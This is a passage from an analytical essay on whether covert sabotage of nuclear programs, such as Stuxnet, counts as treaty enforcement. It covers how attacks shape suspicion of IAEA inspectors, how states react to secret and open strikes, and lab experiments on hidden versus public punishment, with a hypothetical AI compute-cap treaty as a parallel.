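Sabotaging a centrifuge at least stops a state from using it to violate the treaty, however long it delays the program. But the members of the NPT also want to know that the state has no other centrifuges, which is why they have inspectors.

Ford presented covert war as a possible "third way" between giving in to Iran and attacking it openly. Even the open attacks that followed have not given the members that assurance, and a virus in one known plant is very unlikely to do better. The American strikes of June 2025 destroyed the declared sites, but as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, they did not settle whether Iran had been enriching uranium elsewhere, out of the inspectors' sight. There is no confirmed evidence that it had. In March 2026, during another war against Iran, the head of the IAEA said that war could not entirely eliminate the country's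 nuclear program, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 3/19/26* (2026).

### What the other admirals learned

Ford's comparison with Byng weakens his argument. A court martial tried Byng, convicted him of failing to do his utmost against the French, and sentenced him under the navy's published rules. Other admirals knew who had killed him and why. If Byng had drowned on a calm night and the Admiralty had declined to comment, those admirals might not have realized that his death was a punishment for his conduct in battle.

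Ford might answer that governments are good at inferring what others leave unsaid, so they may well know who acted even if no state admits it. Iran publicly blamed the United States and Israel for the killings of its scientists, and by 2012 most people thought they knew who had made Stuxnet.

Other states will find it harder to tell why Iran was attacked. They could conclude that states shouldn't violate the NPT, or that states shouldn't make an enemy of Israel. A planner in a third country who knows that Washington kept quiet about Israel's bomb and reportedly helped to wreck Iran's centrifuges could reasonably conclude that good relations with Washington offer better protection than keeping the treaty. States imposing an open sanction would at least name the offence, even if she doubted that it was their real motive.

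### A symptom of a weak regime?

Horschig calls these operations "counterproliferation", meaning the covert, unconventional use of force against nuclear programs. In her account, states act on their own in this way when diplomacy and the nonproliferation regime are missing, or when they doubt that either will work. Horschig (2024) concludes in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that a stronger regime would make such attacks less necessary. She also calls the attacks illegal and complains that the existing regime largely ignores them and does little to check them.

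Horschig counted seventy known attacks between the early 1940s and 2023. Seven came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period. The first few years of the 2020s had fifteen, more than the whole of the 1980s. She describes the trend as slight. She adds that few attacks remain if one excludes those attributed to Israel, so most states apparently don't turn to sabotage when diplomacy fails.

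The figures only modestly support the idea that these attacks are a symptom of a weak regime. An increase in *known* attacks may partly reflect better reporting. Israel's large share suggests that much of the pattern comes from a few hostile relationships and would look similar however strong the regime was. Stuxnet doesn't fully fit the idea either, since the Council was acting at the time, although Horschig could say that Israel and the United States doubted the Council would succeed.

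Her list is perhaps more useful for showing how little these operations have in common with enforcement. It includes Russian hackers' attempt to break into three American national laboratories in 2022. The United States is one of the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT, and nobody thinks the hackers were punishing it for a breach. An unadmitted attack on a weapons laboratory can look much the same whether its sponsor wants to uphold the treaty or weaken a rival.

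Even if Horschig is right that sabotage is a symptom of weakness, it could still enforce the treaty. A fever is a symptom of infection, but it also helps the body fight one. Kelsen saw self-help similarly, as the way a legal order without strong institutions carries out its sanctions. But the body produces its own fever, while no organ of the nonproliferation regime was involved in Stuxnet, as far as anyone knows.

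### Serving a rule's purpose

The defender's argument leaves out something that enforcement requires. If an accidental fire caused by bad wiring had destroyed State B's data center after the veto, the argument's first three steps would still hold and the fire would have stopped what the rule forbids, but nobody would have enforced the rule.

The defender can repair the argument by adding that somebody caused the harm *because of* the breach. That excludes the fire and a company that only wanted to set back a competitor, but it still includes anyone who objects to the breach, such as a state that refused to join the agreement or hackers who are frightened of AI. To exclude them, the defender has to add that the saboteur was acting for the other members, with some authority to do so. None of the argument's steps supports that claim, which is the point in dispute.

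The steps do support a weaker conclusion, that sabotage can serve the treaty's purpose. The members adopted the cap to keep anyone from training a dangerous model, and no one can train one in a wrecked data center. The members may be glad of the sabotage, and some may think it was morally justified. Whoever cut the nets at the lake likewise served the ban's purpose. But if the fisherman asks the wardens when he may have nets again, they can't give him a date, because they didn't take his nets away.

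## How the accused state comes to see the regime and its inspectors

If saboteurs hit equipment at a site that inspectors had recently searched, the accused state might wonder whether the inspectors told them where to find it. The inspectors may have told nobody, but the state can't check, and it may refuse to let them in next time.

State B's cabinet already has to guess whether the sabotage of the data center was a penalty or an enemy's attack, and it may also suspect that the inspectors showed the saboteur where to strike. That suspicion probably harms the regime most, because B can't prove that it has returned to compliance unless it lets the inspectors in.

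### An inspection three weeks earlier

Suppose the inspectors toured the data center three weeks before someone wrecked it. How much the timing should worry B depends on a few guesses, and the numbers here are invented.

Before the attack, B's security service put the chance that the inspectors were leaking to hostile governments at 10 percent. It thought that if they were leaking, there was a 60 percent chance that the saboteur would hit a site the inspectors had visited within the past month. If they weren't, it put the chance at 10 percent, because the inspectors visit about a tenth of B's data centers each month.

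Of 100 attacks like this one, 10 would involve a leak by the inspectors, and 6 of those 10 would follow a recent inspection. In the other 90 the inspectors would be honest, but 9 of those attacks would follow a recent inspection by chance. So 15 attacks would follow a recent inspection, and 6 of them would involve a leak. B's suspicion should therefore rise from 10 percent to 6 in 15, or 40 percent.

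B still thinks the inspectors are probably honest, but it may bar them anyway. Suppose B gains 3, in trade and goodwill, by letting them back in, and loses 10 if there is a leak. When B put the chance of a leak at 10 percent, the expected loss was 1, so inspections were worth having. At 40 percent, the expected loss is 4, so B does better by keeping the inspectors out.

The result depends on the guesses. If the inspectors visited every data center every month, any site the saboteur chose would have had a recent inspection, and B would have learned nothing from the coincidence. If the saboteur had good satellites and spies, it would have less use for the inspectors' notes. Lowering the 60 percent to 20 percent for that reason would leave B's suspicion at about 18 percent. An official who forgets how often inspectors visit, or how much a rival already knows, will see a link between the inspections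 and the sabotage where there isn't one.

Such errors are hard to correct when no state admits the sabotage. The inspectors can deny leaking, but they can't tell B how the saboteur really found the site, because they don't know.

### The inspectors in Iraq

B's starting figure of 10 percent is not unreasonable, given what happened in Iraq in the 1990s. After the 1991 war, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The commission relied mainly on staff whom national governments lent and paid, as the plan for its successor later acknowledged (United Nations, 2000). Iraq maintained that the United States was using the inspectors as spies. The United States and UNSCOM answered that Iraqi concealment made such intrusive inspections necessary.

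Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* on 6 January 1999 that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had evidence he considered convincing that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi regime. Annan's spokesman said he had no evidence of any kind, according to a report that Global Policy Forum reposted. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that it had ever spied for anybody.

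The Clinton administration then confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept the coded radio traffic of the Iraqi security services that were hiding weapons from the inspectors and also guarding Saddam Hussein. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave Butler and his American deputy the intercepted information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The press reported that the information helped Washington choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

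A second article by Gellman (1999), on 2 March, described a separate operation that UNSCOM had not requested. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras, and from March 1996 it sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. American officials told neither Butler nor his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus.

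This account rests on unnamed officials and classified documents, and Ekeus doubted it. He said Iraqi agents had constantly taken the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that didn't belong. But spokesmen for the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA declined to repeat earlier categorical denials. Butler told associates privately that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". Gellman concluded that both sides had been right, since Iraq was hiding weapons work and the United States was using the inspectors as cover.

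American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control. They went ahead because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely. Their own government would get the intelligence, while the inspectors and every other state that relied on them would suffer much of the harm from discovery.

The disclosures did not end inspections in Iraq by themselves. Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October, and the last UN staff left just before the December bombing. Russia, China and France wanted the Council to lift its sanctions anyway. The scandal more clearly affected the design of the body that replaced UNSCOM.

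In March 1999, a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reported to the Security Council that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned weapons programs and that inspections should continue. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, also recommended that the relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only", so that governments could give inspectors intelligence but get none in return. The panel wanted more staff on the UN's own payroll and passed on a suggestion that a supervisory commission hear Iraq's complaints about inspections. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, read some of this advice as a response to the spying reports.

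In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. China's representative complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authorization, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). Most of UNMOVIC's staff were to be UN employees, whom the Charter bars from taking instructions from any government.

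It is hard to say whether these reforms changed Iraq's opinion of inspectors. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and admitted its inspectors in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

The UNSCOM case is evidence only for the first step of B's inference, because no one has shown that UNSCOM was used for sabotage. It shows that a powerful member of a regime may use inspectors without their knowledge, so their sincere denials may be wrong. Iran had its own reason to suspect this early on. Gellman's sources said that an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be running a listening operation from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. Britain intercepted the message and asked Washington about it in May 1997.

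### Iran, 2010 to 2021

Iran's quarrels with IAEA inspectors began before the public knew of Stuxnet. In June 2010, less than two weeks after the Security Council imposed new sanctions, Iran barred two inspectors, accusing them of filing a false report and disclosing its contents early.

The killing of Iranian scientists then made such complaints more serious. In January 2012 a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. An Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors, and suggested that UN bodies might have leaked information about Iran's scientists.

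Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's nuclear organization, had survived a bomb attack in 2010. On 17 September 2012 he told the IAEA's General Conference that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow, an underground enrichment plant near Qom, on 17 August. He said that early the next morning an inspector had asked to make an unannounced visit. DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012) quotes him asking the delegates, "Does this visit have any connection to that detonation?" According to USIP, an American research institute, he also warned that "terrorists and saboteurs might have intruded the agency". USIP noted that nobody had verified the explosions.

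Abbasi drew roughly the same inference as B's security service, except that here the visit came after the attack. He implied that the saboteurs wanted someone to look at the damage. But if inspectors made unannounced visits once a fortnight on average, about one explosion in fourteen would be followed by a visit the next day by chance. Inspectors are also likely to visit more important plants more often.

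That same month Abbasi told the newspaper *al-Hayat* that Iran had sometimes given false information to protect its nuclear program from foreign intelligence services. If he was telling the truth, fear of spies had already made Iran less honest with the inspectors. But he also had a motive to say this, because it gave his government an excuse for having misled them.

On 27 November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist whom Israel accused of leading Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, and within days the Iranian parliament passed a law that ordered uranium enrichment to a higher level. If other countries did not lift oil and banking sanctions within two months, the law also required the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places at shorter notice.

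The deadline passed, and the extra inspections stopped on 23 February 2021. Under a stopgap deal with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, some of the agency's cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if it got sanctions relief.

In April 2021 a blackout damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Iranian officials again blamed Israel and called the blackout nuclear terrorism, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time. If Iran had seen the blackout as a penalty for enriching too much, it probably would not have responded by enriching more. But Iran was also negotiating with world powers in Vienna that month, and may have wanted to show that sabotage hadn't weakened its bargaining position.

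On 23 June 2021 somebody attacked a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, apparently with a small drone. The attack destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there and badly damaged another. Iran removed all four and for months refused to let the agency replace them, saying that it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used the cameras. Grossi dismissed the idea as absurd.

He had a good argument, because Iran had been keeping the recordings since February and the agency could not have watched them. The presence of cameras at the site also proves little, since the agency had cameras at many of the sites a saboteur would want to hit. But the relay stations in Iraq had also been monitoring equipment, and by Gellman's account the people who ran the inspections didn't know what was inside them. An Iranian security officer who had read about UNSCOM could reasonably ask to open a camera.

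The dispute more or less ended in December, when the agency agreed to let Iranian officials examine a sample camera and Iran agreed to new cameras at Karaj. Soon afterwards Iran moved the work to another site.

### The open strikes of 2025 and their aftermath

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel's attack prevented them. They have still not visited it. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

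The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and in early July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, by the analyst Darya Dolzikova, describes the accusations that accompanied the suspension. Iranian officials claimed that a politically motivated IAEA report had helped prompt the attack. They also complained that Grossi had taken no "preventive and deterrent measures". The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called Grossi's offer to visit the bombed sites "possibly even malign in intent".

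Dolzikova answers that the agency has no power to restrain anyone's air force. She also distinguishes the agency's technical staff, who wrote the report, from the Board, where governments vote. The Board's finding was political in the sense that the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed it and the vote wasn't unanimous. But the report repeated concerns the staff had documented for years, and found no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear program. Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking.

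The separation is probably harder to see from Tehran. Masumy and Malakouti point out in *The Erosion of Authority* that Israel and the United States publicly supported the Board's resolution and then bypassed the agency's procedures by attacking. An Iranian official could easily conclude that the finding and the attack were part of one plan.

Some inspections resumed. Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025. Grossi later told the Security Council that it was meant to address Iran's security worries, the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News reported. By November inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. Iran's Supreme National Security Council had to consider each inspection request, and the bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors. Later that month the Board passed a resolution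 demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June, Grossi signaled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites as part of an interim deal between Washington and Tehran, as ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported. By November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant.

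On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He said the IAEA's request was probably meant to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, told the Board that month that inspection data might help the next attack. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* adds that Iran would reconsider which inspectors to admit. Iran's mission in Vienna said attackers would certainly use inspection data.

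Najafi also accused the agency of "deadly silence" about the strikes, Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reported. By contrast, he said, the agency's governing bodies passed nearly ten resolutions after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. The accusation is unfair to Grossi, who has repeatedly condemned attacks on nuclear sites. It fits the Board better. The Board has passed three resolutions on access since November 2025, but by Najafi's account none addressed the threat of further attacks.

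Iranian officials turned on the inspectors even though everyone knew who had bombed Iran, so an attack need not be secret to ruin an inspectorate's reputation. In 2012, Abbasi suspected that saboteurs had got inside the agency. Gharibabadi and Najafi's later charge doesn't require any inspector to be corrupt. The governments on the Board, including the United States, can learn what survived at a bombed site even from an honest report, and putting inspectors on a UN payroll doesn't change that.

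A state that is attacked openly can at least ask the attacker to stop. In the summer of 2025 Pezeshkian asked France's president, Emmanuel Macron, what guarantee Iran had that nobody would bomb its facilities again if it cooperated. He didn't get one, but a year later Washington and Tehran were negotiating over inspections and an end to the war as parts of the same deal. After the attack on Karaj, no state admitted responsibility, so Iran had no attacker to ask for a guarantee, and the IAEA was the only party it could negotiate with.

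### Suspicion or pretext

On a less sympathetic reading, Iran may have wanted fewer inspections all along and used each attack as an excuse. Some of the timing fits. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, right after the Board voted to report it to the Security Council and years before Stuxnet became known. Members of parliament were working on the 2020 law before Fakhrizadeh was shot. Iran also restricted inspections twice when no sabotage had immediately preceded the decision. In June 2022 it took down 27 cameras because the Board had criticized it, and in September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors after Western governments criticized it again.

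The deal over the recordings also looks more like bargaining than fear. A government that believed camera footage would help the next saboteur would probably not have offered to trade it for sanctions relief, although footage becomes less dangerous with age.

Other evidence fits real suspicion better. Iran accepted new cameras at Karaj once its experts could look inside a sample. A government that only wanted the cameras gone had little reason to do that, though the threat of another vote by the Board may have helped to persuade it. Moving the workshop was costly, but it makes sense if Iran thought its enemies knew too much about the old one. After two rounds of bombing, even a mildly suspicious government might withhold the location of an enrichment plant, but so would a government hiding a weapons program.

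One way to tell the readings apart is to see what Iran does once its stated worry is removed. If it feared leaks, access should improve when it can check the equipment or limit what the inspectors' reports reveal, but if leaks were an excuse, it should find a new objection. The camera dispute suggests that the fear was real. Iran's decision to drop the Cairo agreement suggests an excuse, because it followed a vote in Vienna rather than a leak or an attack. Iran could reply that the Board had ignored the security concerns the agreement was supposed to settle.

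The readings are also less opposed than they look, because Iran's government is divided. President Hassan Rouhani's administration opposed the 2020 law as a threat to diplomacy. The law's sponsors already disliked inspections, but the killing made the sponsors much harder to resist. An excuse of this kind works only if enough other people believe it, and sabotage and killings that nobody admits help make it believable.

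It is nearly impossible to work out how much of the damage came from sabotage. The 2020 law followed a killing, but its deadline was tied to sanctions. The 2025 restrictions followed both overt air strikes and a finding by the Board, which came within a few weeks of each other. Karaj comes closest to isolating the effect of sabotage, since the dispute was about cameras at the workshop that had been attacked. That dispute lasted about six months, and Iran had already stopped the wider inspections for other reasons before it began.

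## How other members respond to hidden and to open enforcement

Iran responded to the attacks on its nuclear program by turning against the inspectors. The treaty's other members had suffered no damage, so they could choose whether to comment. Their reactions also affect the regime's authority, because a government considering breaking a treaty, or punishing another government for doing so, can look at how the members treated the last case.

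The ideal evidence would be two attacks that differed only in whether the attacker admitted them. No such pair exists, but attackers have targeted Iraq's reactor and Iran's centrifuges both secretly and openly.

### Iraq's reactor

In April 1979 explosives damaged the core of a research reactor that France was building for Iraq. The parts were in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, days from shipment. A previously unknown group of French environmentalists claimed responsibility. Later accounts mostly blame Israel, which has never acknowledged the attack. France went on to deliver the reactor, and the Security Council passed no resolution on the explosion.

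On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the same reactor, Osirak, at Iraq's Tuwaitha research center. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards and had not begun operating. This time Israel announced the attack. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that the reactor would have started up within months, and that bombing it after that would have spread radiation over Baghdad. Israel also invoked its right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

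Other governments therefore had a claim to answer, and they did so quickly. The IAEA's Board condemned the raid within five days, and more than twenty governments wrote to the president of the Security Council. Britain, speaking for the European Community, rejected the plea of self-defence. On 19 June the Council adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The Council also held that Iraq was entitled to redress, and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility for the damage, which no state had done for the bomb at La Seyne.

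The members were less willing to act on their judgment. The IAEA cut off its technical assistance to Israel, and the United States temporarily held back four fighter jets. But the United States also threatened to reconsider its participation in the agency if the members suspended Israel. A motion to suspend Israel failed in September 1982, when several European governments opposed it or abstained. The agency's General Conference only rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials for that session.

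The two attacks differed in more than secrecy. The 1979 bomb did much less damage, and it went off in France, so the French government had the first right to complain. Open attacks also don't always draw a reaction. Iranian jets hit Tuwaitha in September 1980, nine months before Israel's did, but Iraq didn't raise the matter and no international body condemned the attack. Between 1984 and 1988 Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr at least seven times. Iran protested, but neither the Council nor the IAEA condemned the raids. In January 1991 General Colin Powell told reporters that American bombing had destroyed Iraq's two working reactors, and no government is known to have complained to the IAEA or the UN about the bombing.

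All of these happened during wars that already had diplomats' attention. Israel wasn't fighting in the Iran–Iraq War, so its raid stood out. Iraq also had many friends in 1981 and raised the raid in one forum after another. An attacker's admission gives the members a chance to judge the attack, but they seem to do so only when somebody with enough support insists.

### The reactor in the Syrian desert

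Nobody insisted on a response in 2007, when Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert, on 6 September. Israel refused to comment and tried to stop Israeli journalists from reporting the raid. It confirmed a strike in Syria that October but did not acknowledge destroying a reactor until 2018.

The Syrian government also said little. Its ambassador complained to the UN that Israel had entered Syrian airspace and dropped munitions. He claimed that they had caused no damage, and he did not ask for a Security Council meeting. At first, only Iran, Russia and North Korea condemned the raid. The head of the Arab League called it unacceptable, but most Arab governments said nothing.

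In April 2008 American officials told reporters that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. The Security Council discussed nonproliferation the next day without mentioning the reactor. ElBaradei, who still headed the IAEA, objected more strongly than most governments. He criticized Washington for withholding its evidence until after the building was destroyed, and Israel for undermining "the due process of verification". He later said he was "horrified by how little protest" the raid had caused.

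In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building destroyed in the 2007 raid was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month, almost four years after the raid, its Board of Governors found Syria in noncompliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which took no action. The members never judged the raid itself.

Secrecy may explain part of the contrast with 1981, since an open raid would have been harder for Syria to ignore and Arab governments would have found it awkward to say nothing. But they stayed silent even after the American briefing, when everyone knew what had happened and who had probably done it. Another explanation is that Iraq had declared its reactor and let inspectors in, while Syria had hidden its reactor. Governments may have felt little sympathy for a state that had been caught cheating. If so, they might have reacted mildly to an open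 raid as well.

### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Stuxnet and the air strikes of 2025 and 2026 hit the same program and, at Natanz, the same site. Apart from Iran, governments said almost nothing in public about Stuxnet, and neither the UN Security Council nor the IAEA's Board passed a resolution on it. The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. By the 2015 conference, most people thought they knew who had made Stuxnet. The members failed to agree that year, but they were divided over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, not Stuxnet.

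The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months into the second war. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe a dispute that began on the first day, when the United States objected to Iran serving as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice presidents. Iran and some other states protested that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked the safeguarded facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Many governments, including Western ones, wanted the conference to express concern about the Board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

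An early draft of the final document covered both subjects. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the drafters replaced this material with one paragraph, which included the line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". They kept a general passage about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. The United States insisted on including the line and omitting any condemnation of the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. Iran rejected the line and wanted the condemnation restored. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

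The United States wanted the members to judge only Iran's breach, and Iran wanted them to judge only the bombing. The members might have found it easier to agree on the breach if nobody had openly bombed Iran for it.

### A judgment avoided or a judgment denied

A defender of secrecy could therefore argue that it protects the regime from disputes among its members. Governments that need each other's votes on inspections and export controls may prefer not to know officially who sabotaged the centrifuges. After the strike on Al Kibar, the members agreed on a final document at their 2010 conference, and in 2015 they did not have to take sides over Stuxnet. After the open strikes of 2025 and 2026, they could not agree on any substantive text.

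The comparison overstates the advantage of secrecy, though. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail, and the one before it broke down over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the Iran conflict as the main cause of the latest failure but adds that something else might have ended the talks anyway. The strikes were also part of a war that had killed Iran's supreme leader. Members would have reacted less strongly to an attack that only broke machines, even if the attackers had admitted it.

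Members have also disagreed over an open attack without causing a review conference to fail. At the 1985 conference, Iraq proposed a text condemning Israel for the Osirak raid. Iran wanted to add Iraq's own bombing of Bushehr, and the United States opposed the Iraqi text. The delegates eventually attached the Iraqi and Iranian texts to the final document as separate statements, which no other state had to endorse.

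Critics of secrecy can answer that when the members avoid the argument, they lose the chance to make a decision that can be cited later. In 1981 they had to decide whether a state may bomb a safeguarded reactor because it suspects the owner's intentions. They decided that it may not, and in 2026 Iran's ambassador was still citing their response before the IAEA's Board. The members never expressed a view of Stuxnet that anyone could cite, and their silence doesn't establish whether such sabotage is allowed.

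In 2024 two scholars suggested a more self-interested reason for the members' restraint. They compared governments' responses to air strikes on nuclear sites between 1980 and 2007, and concluded that the law on such attacks is weak because influential members want to keep the option of attacking as a last resort. The negotiating record partly supports this. In the 1980s, Sweden and others tried to include a general ban on attacking nuclear facilities in a treaty on radiological weapons. Several Western governments resisted, some because a broad ban might protect secret weapons programs, and the effort had ended by 1993. Two conventions that governments adopted in 2005 prohibit damaging nuclear sites, but negotiators aimed them at terrorists and exempted armed forces in wartime.

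The two scholars deliberately left out sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, so their conclusion may not apply to Stuxnet. A government that wants to keep air strikes as an option might still object to code that could spread to its own power plants. But if the scholars are right, some members stayed quiet about sabotage because they didn't mind it, and an admission by the state responsible would only have embarrassed them into saying so.

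Members can also agree in advance whether attacks on nuclear sites are allowed. India and Pakistan have promised not to take part "directly or indirectly" in any action aimed at damaging each other's nuclear installations. Most African states have a treaty against attacks on nuclear sites in their region "by conventional or other means". Both agreements apply whether or not the attacker admits responsibility, and the one between India and Pakistan covers sabotage as well as bombing.

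The critics seem to have the slightly stronger argument about a regime's authority. Members can't settle whether an attack was a proper response to a breach while they pretend not to know about it. But in 2026 they had every opportunity to settle this and couldn't. The open strikes also let outsiders draw lessons. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran’s nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* (2026), a commentary in a Pakistani newspaper, asks why any state should accept safeguards if they don't protect it from bombing. Pakistan has never joined the NPT, but a member could ask the same question.

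### Punishment that only the offender sees

In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary the secrecy of enforcement while holding everything else constant, which they can't do with historical cases. The subjects are students, though, not governments. Most of these experiments use a public goods game, in which each player does best by contributing nothing to a common fund, but the group does best if everyone contributes everything. Members of a treaty on weapons or computing power face a similar problem.

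Xiao and Houser (2006), in *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation*, tested 96 American students, 24 in each version of a game. The students played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, each player received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. Every token in the fund earned each of the four players half a token.

Two versions added a weak fine. Each round had a 50 percent chance of a check, after which the lowest contributor lost up to 10 percent of that round's earnings. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. He keeps his 10 tokens and receives 15 from the fund, for a total of 25. He would have had 20 if he had contributed everything too. A 10 percent fine still leaves him with 22.5, so he would be better off cheating even if he were certain to be punished.

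In the private version, only the player who paid the fine learned of it. In the public version, the whole group learned that a low contributor had paid a fine and how much, but not who. Everything else was the same, and in both versions all players could see an anonymous list of contributions.

Without fines, average contributions fell from about two-thirds of the tokens to one-third. With private fines, contributions were lower in every round and ended at one-fifth. With public fines, they were higher than without fines in 26 of the 30 rounds and hardly declined until near the end. Players contributed all their tokens 34 percent of the time without fines, 27 percent with public fines and 3 percent with private fines. The difference between no fines and public fines could easily be chance.

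Xiao and Houser think that a public fine reminds everyone of the norm, including players who didn't break it. They also considered whether seeing fines instead made players overestimate their risk of being fined. To test this, they ran a fourth version in which players knew that every round had a private fine. Contributions were nearly the same as in the first private version, which makes that explanation less likely. The journal version, *Punish in public* (Xiao and Houser 2011), reports the same pattern.

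The private fine in this game is much less secret than deniable sabotage. The player who paid it knew the rule, the amount and the reason, so his position was roughly that of State B after it received State A's note. If governments behave at all like these students, a private note might help B without making the other members any more willing to keep the cap.

Another experiment suggests the opposite. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, had 132 people in the Boston area play in groups that changed every round. Players could pay one token to take three from another player. In one version, they learned after each round how many tokens others had taken from them. In the other, they learned only the total, after ten rounds. Players contributed 60 to 65 percent of their tokens when punishment stayed hidden until the end, and 35 to 45 percent when they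 saw it after each round.

Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that the fear of punishment can work as well as punishment itself. The size of the difference in contributions between open and hidden punishment is less certain, because they ran only two sessions with open punishment and four with hidden punishment. Contributions were similar in the one open and one hidden session held on the same day.

The size of the penalties may explain why these results differ. The Boston players could lose three tokens for every token another player spent, while Xiao and Houser's fine was too small to make cheating unprofitable. A heavy penalty, such as wrecking a data center, may deter people who can't see it, as long as they expect it. But the Boston players knew from the instructions that others could punish them and that they would learn the total at the end. They played under a published rule with delayed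 notice, rather like the sealed mandate that the members of B's treaty might have agreed to in advance. Players who suffered unexplained losses, and never learned whether anyone had caused them, would be closer to B's position.

*Punish and Voice* comes nearer to testing whether an explanation helps. Late in the punishment phase, contributions averaged 10.65 when players could only fine each other, 9.90 when they could only send messages about how much people ought to contribute, and 14.46 when they could do both. The evidence that these three versions differed is borderline, since differences that large would turn up by chance about 7 percent of the time. Fines and messages then stopped for the last ten rounds, and contributions fell to 3.75 among players who had only had fines and to 9.08 among those who had had both. Such lasting cooperation would help a regime that can't punish every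 year.

### Punishers with a mandate

The experimenter had written the rules, so these players didn't have to wonder whether anyone had the right to fine them. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) studied that right experimentally in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), the players were 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, so they already shared interests outside the game. Some groups had a monitor who could punish members. In one version the members elected the monitor, and in another the experimenters chose one at random.

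The farmers responded more to an elected monitor than to one chosen at random. Baldassarri and Grossman conclude that cooperation depends partly on fear of the penalty and partly on the legitimacy some people derive from their position. A state that decides by itself to enforce a treaty has even less of a mandate than the randomly chosen monitor, who was at least appointed under the rules of the game.

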